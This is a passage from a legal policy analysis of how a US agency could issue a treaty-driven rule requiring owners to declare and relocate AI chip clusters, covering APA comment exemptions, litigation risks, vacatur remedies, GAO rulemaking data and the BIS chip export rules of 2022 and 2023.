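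The split also helps with the waivers. Filling in a form costs much less than moving a cluster, so OIRA might find that the declaration rule is not major. If so, that rule would not face the 60-day wait, even if it rested on the foreign affairs exemption alone. But OIRA could find the rule major if the ban on transfers stopped valuable sales, so the agency should still include a good cause finding.

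The waiting periods would be harder to avoid for the relocation rule, because the agency would probably lose the good cause waiver under the CRA by taking comments. The president would then have to lift the CRA's 60-day wait by executive order. To avoid the APA's 30-day wait, the agency would also need the foreign affairs exemption or a separate good cause finding. It could point out that owners had seen the proposal six weeks earlier and still had 75 days to comply. If both waits applied in full, the last chips would move on 28 September.

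Even with both waivers, this version has no spare days. A week's delay at OIRA or at a receiving facility would put the United States in breach. The agency could gain ten days by cutting the comment period from 30 days to 20, or it could let the large data centres, which need monitoring but not moving, start preparations in April. It could also move clusters in stages, starting with those whose owners agree to go early.

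## Defending the rule in court

Lawsuits would probably begin before any servers were moved. The Supreme Court's decision in *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967) made it common to challenge federal rules before they are enforced, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. The agency would therefore have to defend skipping public comment while owners were still filling in their declarations.

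### Who can sue, and when

Under the APA, anyone harmed by an agency's action can sue. An owner that has to move its servers clearly qualifies. A company that rents time on those servers might also qualify if it could show that the move would interrupt its work.

The challenger does not have to prove that its comments would have changed the rule, and it may not matter that the agency consulted the challenger. In the D.C. Circuit's *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025), TSA had invited comments from airport operators, but not from the public, on a rule about searching airport workers. Cities that run airports sued and won, even though they were among the operators invited. So the agency issuing the consolidation rule could not protect it by privately consulting a dozen cloud companies first.

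Owners normally have six years to sue. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period starts when the rule first injures the person suing, so a start-up that bought its first covered cluster a decade after the rule was issued could still bring a case. Congress could set a shorter deadline in the implementing act and send every challenge to one appeals court. Using a single court would help the government, because that court could settle which test for the foreign affairs exemption applied.

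An implementing act that copied the Hobbs Act should let any "person aggrieved" sue, as the APA does. The Hobbs Act, which governs challenges to several agencies, gives challengers 60 days to sue and lets only a "party" to the agency's proceeding do so. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that neither Texas nor a landowner could challenge a licence for a nuclear waste store, because Texas had only sent in comments and the regulator had refused to admit the landowner to the proceeding. The Court left open whether commenting is enough to make someone a party to a rulemaking. Without a comment period, a chip owner might have no way to become a party before the rule took effect.

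An owner could also ignore the rule and challenge it when the government sought a fine or brought charges. Defendants did this after the Attorney General issued an interim rule in 2007, without prior comment, that applied a sex-offender registration law to people convicted before Congress passed it. The Congressional Research Service discusses two of these prosecutions. In *United States v. Reynolds* (2013), the Third Circuit held that the Attorney General had lacked good cause and threw out the conviction. In *United States v. Johnson* (2011), the Fifth Circuit also found no good cause but upheld the conviction because the error was harmless.

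A chip owner accused of breaking the rule could argue in its defence that the rule is invalid, unless Congress has expressly ruled out such defences. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Hobbs Act does not oblige trial courts to accept an agency's reading of a statute in later enforcement cases. Breaking the rule and relying on this defence is risky for the owner, because a court that upholds the rule can go on to impose the penalty. The defence is also a problem for the government, which could win an early case in Washington and lose a prosecution elsewhere two years later.

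### What a court still reviews

Neither exemption removes a rule from judicial review under the APA. A judge who agreed that the agency could skip comment would still ask whether the statute authorised the rule and whether the agency had acted reasonably. Judges defer more to an agency's policy choices than to its reading of a statute, provided that the agency considered the important parts of the problem and gave an explanation that fits its evidence.

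TSA passed this review in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* (Rao, 2026). In March 2023 the agency issued an emergency order requiring certain airports to list their critical computer systems within 30 days and submit a cybersecurity plan within 90. Spokane's airport objected that Congress had not explicitly given TSA power over cybersecurity and that compliance would cost too much. Judge Rao held that TSA's broad mandate to deal with threats to aviation covered hacking. TSA had also described recent attacks and responded to the airport's practical complaints when it refused to reconsider the order. The court did not decide whether TSA had good cause under the APA.

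The 2025 rule on commercial driver's licences did badly on the same questions. The D.C. Circuit found that the agency had probably given too little thought to drivers who had built their careers around their licences. The agency had predicted, without citing evidence, that these drivers would find similar work at minimal cost, yet elsewhere in the rule it had called the licence "a high-value economic credential". An agency regulating chips could easily make the same mistake by arguing that owners value their chips enough to hide them, then dismissing the loss of direct access as trivial.

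Government lawyers also argued that the licence rule rested on a different section of the statute, which did not require consultation with the states. The judges refused to consider that argument because the agency had not relied on it when it issued the rule. The requirement to give reasons when issuing a rule therefore applies to the whole rule, not just the good cause finding.

An agency that relies on the foreign affairs exemption does not have to publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, so it could lawfully issue a bare list of obligations. But a judge would have little to review if an owner challenged the agency's choice of 30 days for declarations or of a particular building in Virginia. The agency should therefore publish its reasons even where section 553 does not require them.

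### How skipping comment affects the defence

Public comment lets an agency hear objections while it can still answer them. If a hospital explained during a comment period that its diagnostic system could not tolerate a two-day shutdown, the agency could change the rule or say why it would not. Without that period, the hospital might first raise the point in court, where the government's lawyers could not supply a new explanation. The agency's record would also contain fewer facts about the costs of moving chips and the alternatives.

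Skipping comment can also deprive the agency of a useful defence. Courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the rulemaking. Congress wrote a version of this bar into aviation law, and TSA invoked it in the D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (2011), a case about airport body scanners. Judge Ginsburg replied that the bar applies only if there was a proceeding in which someone could have objected, and TSA had not held one.

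In the Spokane case, the same statute helped TSA. The airport had asked TSA to reconsider its emergency order, but had not raised the argument that a separate oversight board might have to ratify the order within 90 days. Rao refused to consider that argument in court, noting that TSA could have sought ratification at a board meeting while the airport's request was pending. Congress could create a similar process for chip owners, require the agency to decide each request quickly, and bar courts from hearing objections that nobody raised in the process. The agency would then learn of most problems before it reached court.

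Besides saving time, skipping comment helps in litigation by sparing the agency from answering comments in ways that might reveal sensitive information, the risk that Migala describes. In the Spokane case, the government gave classified evidence about cyberattacks to the judges, who read it but relied only on the public record. The agency defending a consolidation rule should likewise try to publish enough evidence to win without its secret material.

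A comment period also gives challengers more steps to attack. In *Spirit Airlines v. TRAN* (2026), the Fifth Circuit cancelled a Transportation Department rule because the department had consulted the public on the rule but not properly on a study used in its cost-benefit analysis. The department agreed to the cancellation, so the case is not strong evidence of what a court would order over an agency's objection. Still, an agency that rushed a 15-day comment period and then relied on new estimates of moving times could have its rule challenged on the same ground.

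### Claiming both exemptions

Agencies sometimes claim several exemptions for one rule. The Congressional Research Service cites a June 2025 rule on civil penalties for immigration violations that invoked good cause, foreign affairs and the exemption for rules of procedure. The agency writing the consolidation rule should claim both good cause and foreign affairs, because a court could uphold the rule on either ground but could not rely on one the agency had left out. TSA, which had not claimed good cause for its body scanners, asked the court to confirm that it could do so if the case went back to the agency, but the court declined to express a view.

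The foreign-affairs and good-cause claims can still undermine each other. If the agency says that comments could not change the rule because the treaty fixes its terms, but then promises under good cause to revise the rule in response to comments, a judge might reasonably ask which is true. The treaty may fix the 16-chip threshold but not the list of receiving facilities. If so, the agency should state, clause by clause, which terms the treaty fixes.

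The agency should also support each claim with its own facts. It should support the foreign affairs claim with the treaty's text and a statement from the negotiators, and the good cause claim with the timeline and evidence that owners are dispersing chips. If it supports both with one paragraph about urgency, a judge who finds no emergency may reject both.

### Claims against a rule outside the APA

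If the agency issued its rule under ECRA, an owner could not bring APA claims about missing comments or poor explanations. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how limited the remaining claims are. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. In 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List for using forced labour, which Changji denied. Changji argued that ECRA allowed Commerce to list companies only over matters such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights.

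Because ECRA excludes APA review, Changji had to argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Courts developed this kind of claim for cases in which no statute lets a person sue. To succeed, a challenger must show all of the following:

- any bar on court review is implied, not express;
- there is no other way to get the claim reviewed;
- the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific statutory prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

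Changji failed on the last point because nothing in ECRA specifically prohibited the listing. The act lets Commerce take other actions necessary to carry it out, and its stated purposes include protecting human rights. The court declined to examine whether Commerce had enough evidence of forced labour or had explained itself properly, because that would have restored the review Congress had excluded. It also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim.

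In *NRC v. Texas*, the Supreme Court warned that challengers often "dress up" an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. It also held that an ultra vires claim is usually unavailable to anyone who has an adequate statutory route to court.

A chip owner's best response would be to argue that the exclusion does not apply, because ECRA does not cover moves between American buildings. If the court agreed, it would review the rule under the APA, and the agency would probably lose for lack of authority. If the court instead asked only whether ECRA specifically prohibits domestic relocation, the agency might win, because the act does not mention it. A court would probably decide for itself whether the exclusion applied before using such a lenient test, but *Changji* makes the outcome less certain than it would be based on ECRA's text alone.

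Courts can generally hear constitutional claims too. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), they will not read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress clearly says so. Changji also claimed a violation of due process, but the appeal did not include that claim. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a prosecution under the earlier export control law, the Ninth Circuit accepted that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that the government had exceeded its delegated powers. An owner could separately seek compensation for a taking of property, but Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* describes a recent case in which the plaintiffs could not get an order against the government's action because money damages were available.

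### Stopping the rule while the case continues

Most cases would take far longer than the treaty's 120 days. The body-scanner case took a year from filing to decision, and the airport workers' case took nearly two. An owner facing a deadline to ship its servers would therefore ask the court for a temporary order. To get one, it would have to show that it was likely to win and that it faced harm a later victory could not repair. The court would also weigh the harm to the government and the public.

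Such an order can come quickly. In the driver's licence case, the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule 45 days after publication because it threatened to destroy some drivers' businesses. The government asked for a narrower order, but the court suspended the rule "in whole". Judge Henderson dissented, citing the rule's later comment period as one reason to leave it in force. In the airport workers' case, by contrast, the court refused to suspend TSA's rule and then found it unlawful almost two years after it took effect.

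Whether an owner could show irreparable harm could depend on what the consolidation rule required it to do. An owner that only had to fill in a declaration would struggle to show such harm unless doing so would, for example, expose trade secrets. A small laboratory that had to shut down its only cluster for weeks would have a stronger case, and an owner ordered to destroy its chips would have the strongest.

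### Harmless error

The APA requires courts to consider whether an agency's mistake was harmful. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts rarely excuse a complete failure to seek comments, because they cannot tell what people would have said. They do not excuse it if its effect is at all uncertain, and the government usually wins only when the rule was the one reasonable choice.

In a related argument, TSA said that public comment on its rule for searching airport workers would have had limited value because the rule mainly affected airport operators and TSA would have withheld many security details anyway. The D.C. Circuit rejected this, noting that the workers who would be searched might have had something useful to say. Likewise, a chip cluster's users and technicians may know things about moving it that its owner does not.

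The government would have a decent harmless-error argument for the 16-chip threshold, which the agency could not have changed without breaching the treaty, but a hopeless one for the choice of receiving facilities. In *Johnson*, the Fifth Circuit excused the error partly because the Attorney General had already considered the defendant's arguments. An agency that collected objections informally before issuing its rule, and answered them in the text, could make a similar claim.

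If the agency's only mistake was to skip the 30-day wait before the rule took effect, the consequences would be milder. Two appeals courts have treated such a rule as ineffective for 30 days and valid afterwards. Under that approach, a rule published on 1 April would bind owners from 1 May, and the government could not penalise anyone for transferring chips in between.

### Vacatur and its alternatives

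When the error is harmful, courts usually vacate the rule, which cancels it. They can instead remand without vacatur, which sends the rule back for correction but leaves it in force. Under *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), courts weigh the seriousness of the agency's mistake against the disruption vacatur would cause. They generally treat a failure to take comments as serious enough to justify vacatur, even when they would be more lenient about a poor explanation.

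The D.C. Circuit made an exception for TSA's body scanners, leaving the policy in force but telling the agency to act promptly. By the end of 2010, TSA was using 486 scanners at 78 airports, and the court thought cancelling the policy would severely disrupt an essential security operation. The court had also rejected the legal objections to the scanners themselves.

TSA did not publish a proposal until March 2013, 20 months after the decision, and still had no final rule in the summer of 2015. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, then asked the court to order one. The court ruled against the government, according to CEI's *Court Rules against Government in TSA Body Scanner Case*, and TSA issued the final rule in March 2016. It kept using the scanners on passengers for the almost five years between their procedural win and the final rule.

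In *City of Billings*, the D.C. Circuit put more pressure on TSA by vacating its rule on searching airport workers but withholding the mandate, the document that puts an appeals court's judgment into effect. The court will issue the mandate only when TSA adopts a lawful rule or decides it no longer needs one. Until then, the existing rule stays in force, and TSA must report on its progress every 60 days. The Notice & Comment blog called this remedy unusual and distinguished it from remand without vacatur, whose legality some judges and scholars dispute.

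The government would probably ask for the same treatment for a consolidation rule. It could argue that cancelling the rule would put the United States in breach of the treaty and let owners scatter chips that inspectors had just found. This argument is strong for declarations and the ban on transfers, but weaker for relocation if the clusters are already sealed in place. Progress reports every 60 days would be too infrequent for a 120-day treaty, so a court should ask for one every week or two.

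### The effect of *Trump v. CASA*

In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country. Six justices concluded that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the people who sued complete relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in the second Trump administration before the decision and 16 new cases in the year after it.

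*Trump v. CASA* left open whether courts may still cancel a rule for everyone under the APA, a remedy known as vacatur, as the majority said in a footnote quoted in Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA*. Bloomberg Government's *Top Court's Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law* notes that vacatur has much the same practical effect as a nationwide injunction. Several justices have doubted that the APA authorises it. The Supreme Court had also avoided the issue in *United States v. Texas* (2023), according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*.

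Lower courts have so far continued to vacate rules for everyone. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes a decision that relied on the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful agency action and on a 2025 First Circuit ruling. The textual argument for this approach is that Congress told courts to act against the rule itself, and a rule cannot easily be void for one company and valid for another. The opposing argument is that "set aside" may mean only that the judge disregards the rule when deciding the case.

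*CASA* would matter most for a consolidation rule that is not subject to the APA. An owner that won an ultra vires claim against an ECRA rule could not ask for vacatur under the APA. It would need an injunction, which would normally protect only the owners that had sued. Owners could seek wider protection through a class action. Without one, a university that joined the lawsuit could keep its 24 chips, while a university that had the same number but did not join would have to move them. The other parties to the treaty would probably object to even that partial exception.

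### Whether later comments cure the defect

If a court rejects an agency's good-cause claim, the final rule may still survive if the agency took comments after issuing the interim rule. Courts used to be sceptical of this. In *Maryland v. EPA* (1975), the Fourth Circuit reasoned that commenting after an agency has made all its crucial decisions is not the same as helping to shape them. Some courts ignored later comments, while others asked whether the agency had kept an open mind.

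The Supreme Court rejected the open-mindedness test in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In 2017, three departments had issued interim rules, without prior comment, that let more employers refuse on religious or moral grounds to cover contraception in their health plans. The departments then took comments and issued final rules in 2018 with few changes. The Court upheld the procedure for the final rules because the interim rules had given adequate notice, the public had been able to comment, and the departments had explained the final rules and published them more than 30 days before they took effect. It did not matter that the departments had called the earlier documents interim final rules instead of proposals.

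This gives an agency a strong reason to finish its final rule quickly. A final rule can also make a challenge to the interim rule moot, as one did for EPA's steel mill deadlines. An agency that took comments on the consolidation rule until 16 May and issued a final version on 1 June might never have to defend its good cause finding.

But *Little Sisters* does not cure everything the agency did under the interim rule, even if it cures the final one. If the government fined an owner for transferring chips on 20 April, the owner could still argue that no valid rule existed on that date. The facts were also more favourable to the departments than they would be to an agency that had already moved people's property. A trial court blocked the interim contraception rules in December 2017, soon after the comment period closed and before the departments issued the final rules, so the departments could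 still have changed their minds easily. If the chip agency ordered a laboratory's servers destroyed on 5 May, nothing in *Little Sisters* suggests that a comment on 10 May could help the laboratory.

A court can still find a rule unreasonable even if the procedure used to issue it was valid. After the Supreme Court's decision, the states went back to the trial court with their other arguments. In August 2025 that court vacated the final contraception rules as arbitrary (Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2025), eight years after the departments had first issued them without comment.

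### A consolidation rule set aside on day 60

Suppose the agency had not split its rule. On 1 April, the day the treaty entered into force, it issued one interim final rule that required declarations, banned unauthorised transfers and ordered owners of clusters outside declared facilities to move them by 15 July. Owners of older chips could avoid the cost of shipping by destroying them under supervision. An owner sued at once, and the judge agreed to decide the whole case quickly.

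By 31 May, day 60, owners had declared 600 clusters that had to leave their buildings. They had moved 240 and destroyed 60, and 300 were still in place. That day the judge ruled that the treaty required consolidation but did not dictate which facilities or schedule the agency chose. The judge also ruled that the agency had not shown good cause for skipping public comment on those choices. The judge could then choose among several orders.

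| Court's order | 300 clusters still in place | 240 clusters already moved |
|---|---|---|
| Vacate the whole rule at once | Owners may keep, sell or disperse them | Owners may ask for them back, and the rule no longer stops them from moving them |
| Vacate only the relocation duty | They stay put, declared and under the transfer ban | They probably stay where they are, unless the agency approves a return |
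| Vacate, but delay the effect of the judgment | Owners must keep moving them unless the judge pauses that duty | They stay while the agency writes a new rule |
| Remand without vacatur | Owners must move them by 15 July | They stay |

None of these orders would restore the 60 destroyed clusters. The APA does not allow claims for money damages, so the clusters' owners would have to seek compensation separately, and the government would argue that they had chosen to destroy them. Owners who had paid to ship their servers could not recover that money under the APA either.

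Cancelling the whole rule would do the most damage to the treaty. The government would still know where the 300 clusters had been on 1 May, but it could not stop their owners from moving them on the evening of the ruling. To restore the relocation duty, the agency would have to propose a new rule, take comments for 30 days and spend another 15 days finishing it. Even if the agency and the president lawfully waived every later delay, the new rule could not bind owners before 15 July. With 75 days for the moves, the last chips would arrive on 28 September, 60 days after the treaty deadline of 30 July. If the agency had taken comments on relocation from the start, the moves would have finished on the deadline.

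The government would ask the judge to leave the rule in force, and could cite *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative v. Veneman* (2002) as precedent. In that case, the Agriculture Department had not taken public comments before paying farmers in surplus sugar to plough under part of their crop. The D.C. Circuit found the department's procedure unlawful but did not vacate the programme, because the crops were already gone and that could not be undone.

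The precedent fits the chips that owners have already destroyed, and perhaps those they have moved, but not the 300 clusters still in place, for which the judge can still preserve a real choice. Extending it to cases like these would also give agencies an incentive to force people to comply before a judge could hear them, because irreversible compliance would protect an unlawful rule from vacatur. Judges who noticed that incentive would be more inclined to suspend such a rule in its first few weeks.

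In this example, the best order would probably vacate the relocation duty and leave the declarations and transfer ban in force. A court can do that only if the remaining provisions work without the vacated ones and the agency would have adopted them on their own. The agency should state in the rule that both conditions are met and give separate reasons for each part. Issuing two rules from the start, as in the split version, would make the separation much clearer.

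The agency should also impose the most easily reversed duties first. If a court cancels a transfer ban, the owner can sell the servers the next day. A completed move costs more to reverse, so the agency should try to take comments before requiring relocation. Destruction, permanent disabling and forced sale should wait for a final rule made after comment. Until then, inspectors could seal an older cluster in place or put it in monitored storage. Either step would prevent it from running a prohibited training job while still allowing the owner to get it back.

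Waiting to destroy the chips would have some drawbacks. Storage takes space, seals can fail, and other governments might see destruction as better proof that the United States was keeping its promise. But the draft treaty's 120-day limit applies to finding and consolidating the chips, not to destroying them, so it would give the agency no good reason to order destruction before hearing from the owners.

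## What is lost without prior comment, and what can replace it

Both exemptions let an agency skip public comment, but neither stops it from asking for views. An agency confident of winning in court would still have to decide whether its consolidation rule would work better if it heard from chip owners first.

### The case for acting first

Suppose China has started sealing its clusters when the United States asks for public comment on whether the threshold should be 16 chips. American lawyers would see this as routine, but officials in Beijing might think that Washington was reopening terms it had signed, and slow down until they saw the final rule. Chip owners would also ask for exceptions, and other governments could copy any that the agency granted.

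The Commerce Department's comment period on its nuclear inspection rule did not stop the Additional Protocol from going ahead. But no other country was giving up equipment in step with American companies, so the case is weak evidence of how China would react to a delay over chips.

Secrecy is a reason to limit comment on some parts of the rule, such as inspection methods. Comments could also reveal secrets. A laboratory that explained why it could not move its servers would reveal their location to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Agencies can address this by accepting confidential comments, as BIS does for its chip export rules by letting a company file both a confidential version and a public one. A useful public debate about the government's own secret evidence is much harder to hold, because owners cannot respond to evidence they are not allowed to see.

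Comments can also do little to change terms that negotiators have already agreed. A university might pay a lawyer to argue against the 16-chip threshold, then read in the final rule that the treaty had already settled it. That could leave the university more resentful than if the agency had never asked. The agency could avoid this by saying which questions were still open, such as the choice of receiving facilities. The existence of settled terms is therefore a better reason for limiting the scope of comments than for not inviting them at all.

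### The case for hearing owners first

Large cloud companies would probably be heard under any procedure, because they employ lobbyists and officials know whom to call. The owner of 24 chips has no lobbyist or contacts at the agency, which may not know that this owner exists until the declarations arrive. A public comment period is the main stage of rulemaking at which such owners can speak without an invitation. Skipping it would leave the agency with the views of the companies that can most easily afford to comply.

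The law professor Arthur Bonfield made the classic case for more public participation in this field in *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA* (1972). He accepted that the government has to act effectively, quickly and cheaply, but thought society's interest in involving affected people early was too important to set aside for "minor inconvenience or expense to government". Migala notes that Bonfield relied mainly on the committee reports, dictionaries and later practice, and did not investigate the exemption's deeper origins. That makes Bonfield a weaker guide to what Congress meant in 1946, but it does not affect his argument about what the law should be.

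The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, took a similar position in 1973. The title of its Recommendation 73-5 called for the "elimination" of the military and foreign affairs exemption from the rulemaking requirements. In a separate statement, ACUS favoured "limiting or eliminating" the exemption, as long as safeguards remained for the parts of those functions that need protection. Congress has left the exemption in place. Without it, an agency could still issue an urgent treaty rule without comment, but it would need evidence of good cause.

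Donohue adds that the exemption matters more now than it did in 1946, when neither the Department of Defense nor the Central Intelligence Agency existed. The intelligence community alone now has 18 members, and many national security rules affect Americans' liberty and property. Donohue sees the APA as a way to hold these agencies to account and make them respond to the people they affect. In 2014, for example, a federal court in Oregon held that the process for challenging inclusion on the No Fly List violated the APA, and the government then changed the process. Because a lawsuit brought about that change, the example is better evidence for judicial review than for prior comment.

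Some rules issued without comment would still meet Bonfield's standard, because breaching a treaty is much more than a minor inconvenience. But if the agency had six months between the treaty's signature and its entry into force and simply preferred not to use them for comments, it would be hard to show that asking for comments would have caused more than a minor inconvenience.

### How often agencies skip comment, and whether they answer it later

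The 35% and 44% figures that the Congressional Research Service cites come from GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), which covered 568 major rules and about 30,000 others published from 2003 to 2010. Agencies therefore issued roughly 200 major rules without a proposal. They asked for comments afterwards on 63% of these.

Agencies did not always reply to comments. The Department of Health and Human Services received 4,627 comments on a rule defining "pre-existing condition" for health insurance and never officially responded, according to The Regulatory Review's *GAO Calls on Agencies to Respond to All Comments*. Officials said that about 4,100 of the comments concerned one aspect of the rule and that the department had used them in later guidance, The Hill's *Study* reported. GAO objected that in such cases "the public does not know whether the agency considered their comments". It asked the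 White House budget office to encourage agencies to respond to comments on major rules, but the office declined, according to BioWorld.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers a later period, January 2013 to January 2025, in which agencies published 1,177 major rules. Of these, 116 interim final rules and 12 direct final rules had no prior proposal, about 11% of the total. The study counted only rules that agencies had labelled interim or direct final, and missed any without a prior proposal that were published simply as final rules, so the figure does not show that the practice had fallen from 35%.

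The same difference affects GAO's most encouraging finding, that agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules. GAO describes this as an increase from the earlier 63%, but agencies normally invite comments on interim final rules, so a sample of such rules was bound to show a high rate.

Agencies received comments on 109 of the 116 interim rules, including more than 120,000 on one of them. They later issued final versions of 52 and discussed the comments in 49 of those, or about 42% of all the interim rules. The other 64 had no final rule, and GAO could not tell whether agencies had taken the comments into account. Thirty of the 116 concerned emergency loans to small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of those may have ended before a final version was worth writing.

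Agencies also published less analysis in emergencies. Before the pandemic, 38 of 41 interim rules included information on expected costs and benefits, compared with 18 of the 55 that responded to COVID-19. An agency in a hurry may therefore have neither its own estimate of the burden nor the owners' estimates.

GAO's numbers provide very little evidence about treaties. Only three of the 116 interim rules relied on the military or foreign affairs exemption, and one of those was about helping service members return to civilian life. GAO also did not judge whether agencies were right to skip comment.

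It is harder to measure how much comments improve rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) surveyed 52 programme offices at ten agencies, and almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. However, officials were describing their own work, and a substantive change can be small. The survey is evidence that comment is not usually a mere formality, but it does not show how often comments prevented a serious mistake.

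### The chip export rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips before taking public comment. Its interim final rule, released on 7 October 2022, restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS then received 43 relevant comments on 78 topics and responded in two new interim rules in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

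Many commenters had trouble understanding what the first rule required. One wrote that only a small group of specialists in both semiconductors and export law could fully understand it, and that smaller companies, and even large foreign ones, would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. Another estimated that the rule affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, each of which someone would have to check. A third had contacted BIS soon after publication and thought the agency did not seem ready to give advice on the rule.

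BIS denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the calculation that decides whether a chip is covered. The original rule also applied to any other listed item that met or exceeded the chip limits. BIS replaced that general wording with specific entries in nine categories of its control list, so that exporters could look up their products. It also added a temporary general licence, a new licence exception, and five warning signs to help companies spot suspicious orders.

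Besides responding to complaints, BIS extended the controls to many more countries and changed the technical limits to make them more effective. The 2022 limits had applied only to chips that exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, and within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data below that speed. BIS dropped that criterion in 2023. A comment period before the first rule might not have exposed the gap, because the companies that understood it best could profit from it. Comments are more reliable for finding requirements that are too strict or unclear than for finding loopholes.

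BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, whose members come largely from industry, before issuing the 2022 rule. The confusion that followed suggests that a few experts cannot stand in for the much larger group who have to apply a rule.

Several commenters asked BIS to consult the public before issuing future rules, or at least to allow more time before rules took effect. BIS agreed that both steps have benefits. But it argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That is a good argument against a six-month delay, but it does not show that a delay of a few weeks would have done the same damage.

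BIS also published proposals during an earlier reform, when it took over control of some items from the State Department. It explained that there was less urgency because those items were already controlled. The same reasoning supports taking comments on relocation once a transfer ban is in force.

The main revision took effect on 17 November 2023, more than 13 months after the first rule appeared, and most answers to comments came only about a month earlier. If a consolidation rule published on 1 April followed the same schedule, owners would get answers about eight months after the treaty deadline, long after they had moved their servers.

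### Compliance and repeal

Supporters of prior comment often argue that people are more willing to obey a rule if someone has listened to them. This matters for small clusters, because inspectors would struggle to find an owner who chose not to declare one. The argument is reasonable, but experience with chip rules does not prove it. BIS agreed that more time to prepare can reduce confusion and improve compliance, but neither BIS nor the commenters it was answering offered figures. They were also discussing how well people understand the rule, which a clear form and a telephone helpline might improve as much as a hearing. GAO's figures do not test the argument either, because GAO counted proposals, comments and replies but not violations.

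Prior comment could reduce compliance by giving dishonest owners time to hide their chips. It could also increase compliance among owners who felt fairly treated, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. The agency could get some idea by comparing declarations with manufacturers' sales records, but only after it had chosen its procedure.

The evidence on whether prior comment protects a rule from repeal is also weak. BIS issued both its 2022 controls and the AI Diffusion Rule without prior comment. The 2022 controls were amended many times but outlasted the administration that wrote them, while the next administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule within four months. BIS did propose and take comments on a rule requiring reports from AI developers, but never finalized it. Politics explains these outcomes better than procedure does. Comparing repeal rates across the government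 would also be misleading, because agencies often skip comment for emergency rules that they expect to be short-lived.

If a court accepted that the consolidation rule involved a foreign affairs function, a later president could claim the same exemption to repeal it immediately, without taking comments. This would be true even if the agency had taken comments on the original rule, because the exemption depends on what a rule does, not how the agency made it. But a comment record would give the later agency more to explain. If owners and engineers had shown that the moves were safe and affordable, an agency that repealed the rule on the ground that they were unsafe or too expensive would have to address that evidence.

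### When an agency promises to listen

An agency could skip the formal procedure and promise to consult owners voluntarily. Several departments made standing promises of this kind in the early 1970s, and most have since withdrawn them.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which helps small companies with loans and winning government contracts, is the latest agency to do so. In 1974 it committed to taking comments even on rules covered by the APA's exemption for loans, grants, benefits and contracts. It ended that policy on 31 August 2026 in a final rule called *Rescinding Unnecessary Notice and Comment Procedures*. Tompkins, Freund and colleagues (2026) report in *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice and Comment Procedures* that the SBA wanted to act "more nimbly in response to changing circumstances" and expected to save $32,340 a year. The SBA took no comments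 on the change, which it described as procedural, and put it into effect the same day.

The SBA may still ask for comments case by case. But the law firm Schwabe's *SBA Removes a Rulemaking Safeguard* points out that the SBA will decide whether comments would be useful before hearing about the practical problems they might reveal. A company could then discover an unworkable requirement only after committing money to a contract, and the smallest companies would be least able to afford a lawsuit.

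The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Labor dropped similar policies in 2025. The Department of Agriculture did so in 2013, after taking public comment for 30 days. In May 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a case that touched on the health department's change because the challengers lacked standing. Tompkins and colleagues report that the judge also rejected the argument that long voluntary practice had added to what the law required.

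The SBA's policy never covered foreign affairs, so its repeal would not change the procedure for the consolidation rule. The repeal could affect a related programme, for instance if the SBA offered small owners grants or loans to pay for moving their servers. It also shows that relying on an agency's voluntary promise is risky, since the SBA kept this one for 52 years and then ended it in a day. Any right to be heard on chip consolidation would be safer in the implementing act than in an agency policy.

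### Substitutes for prior comment

No substitute gives owners everything that ordinary notice and comment does, but some come close if the agency starts them early. The table assumes the agency begins the first two substitutes before the treaty enters into force.

| Substitute | Time used from the 120 days | What owners gain | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment during ratification | None | A chance to contest the treaty's fixed terms | A duty on anyone to reply |
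| Advance notice at signature | None | An open invitation to raise practical problems | The final wording of the rule |
| Technical consultation | Days | A check on hardware definitions and moving times | The views of owners the agency does not know |
| Closed briefings | Days | Some access to sensitive reasons | Public scrutiny |
| Ten-day comment window | About 15 days, with time for answers | A chance to object to the actual text | Time for small owners to find help |
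| Expiry date | None | A fresh decision later | Any say before the rule binds |
| Binding date for answers | None | A reasoned reply | Any say before the rule binds |

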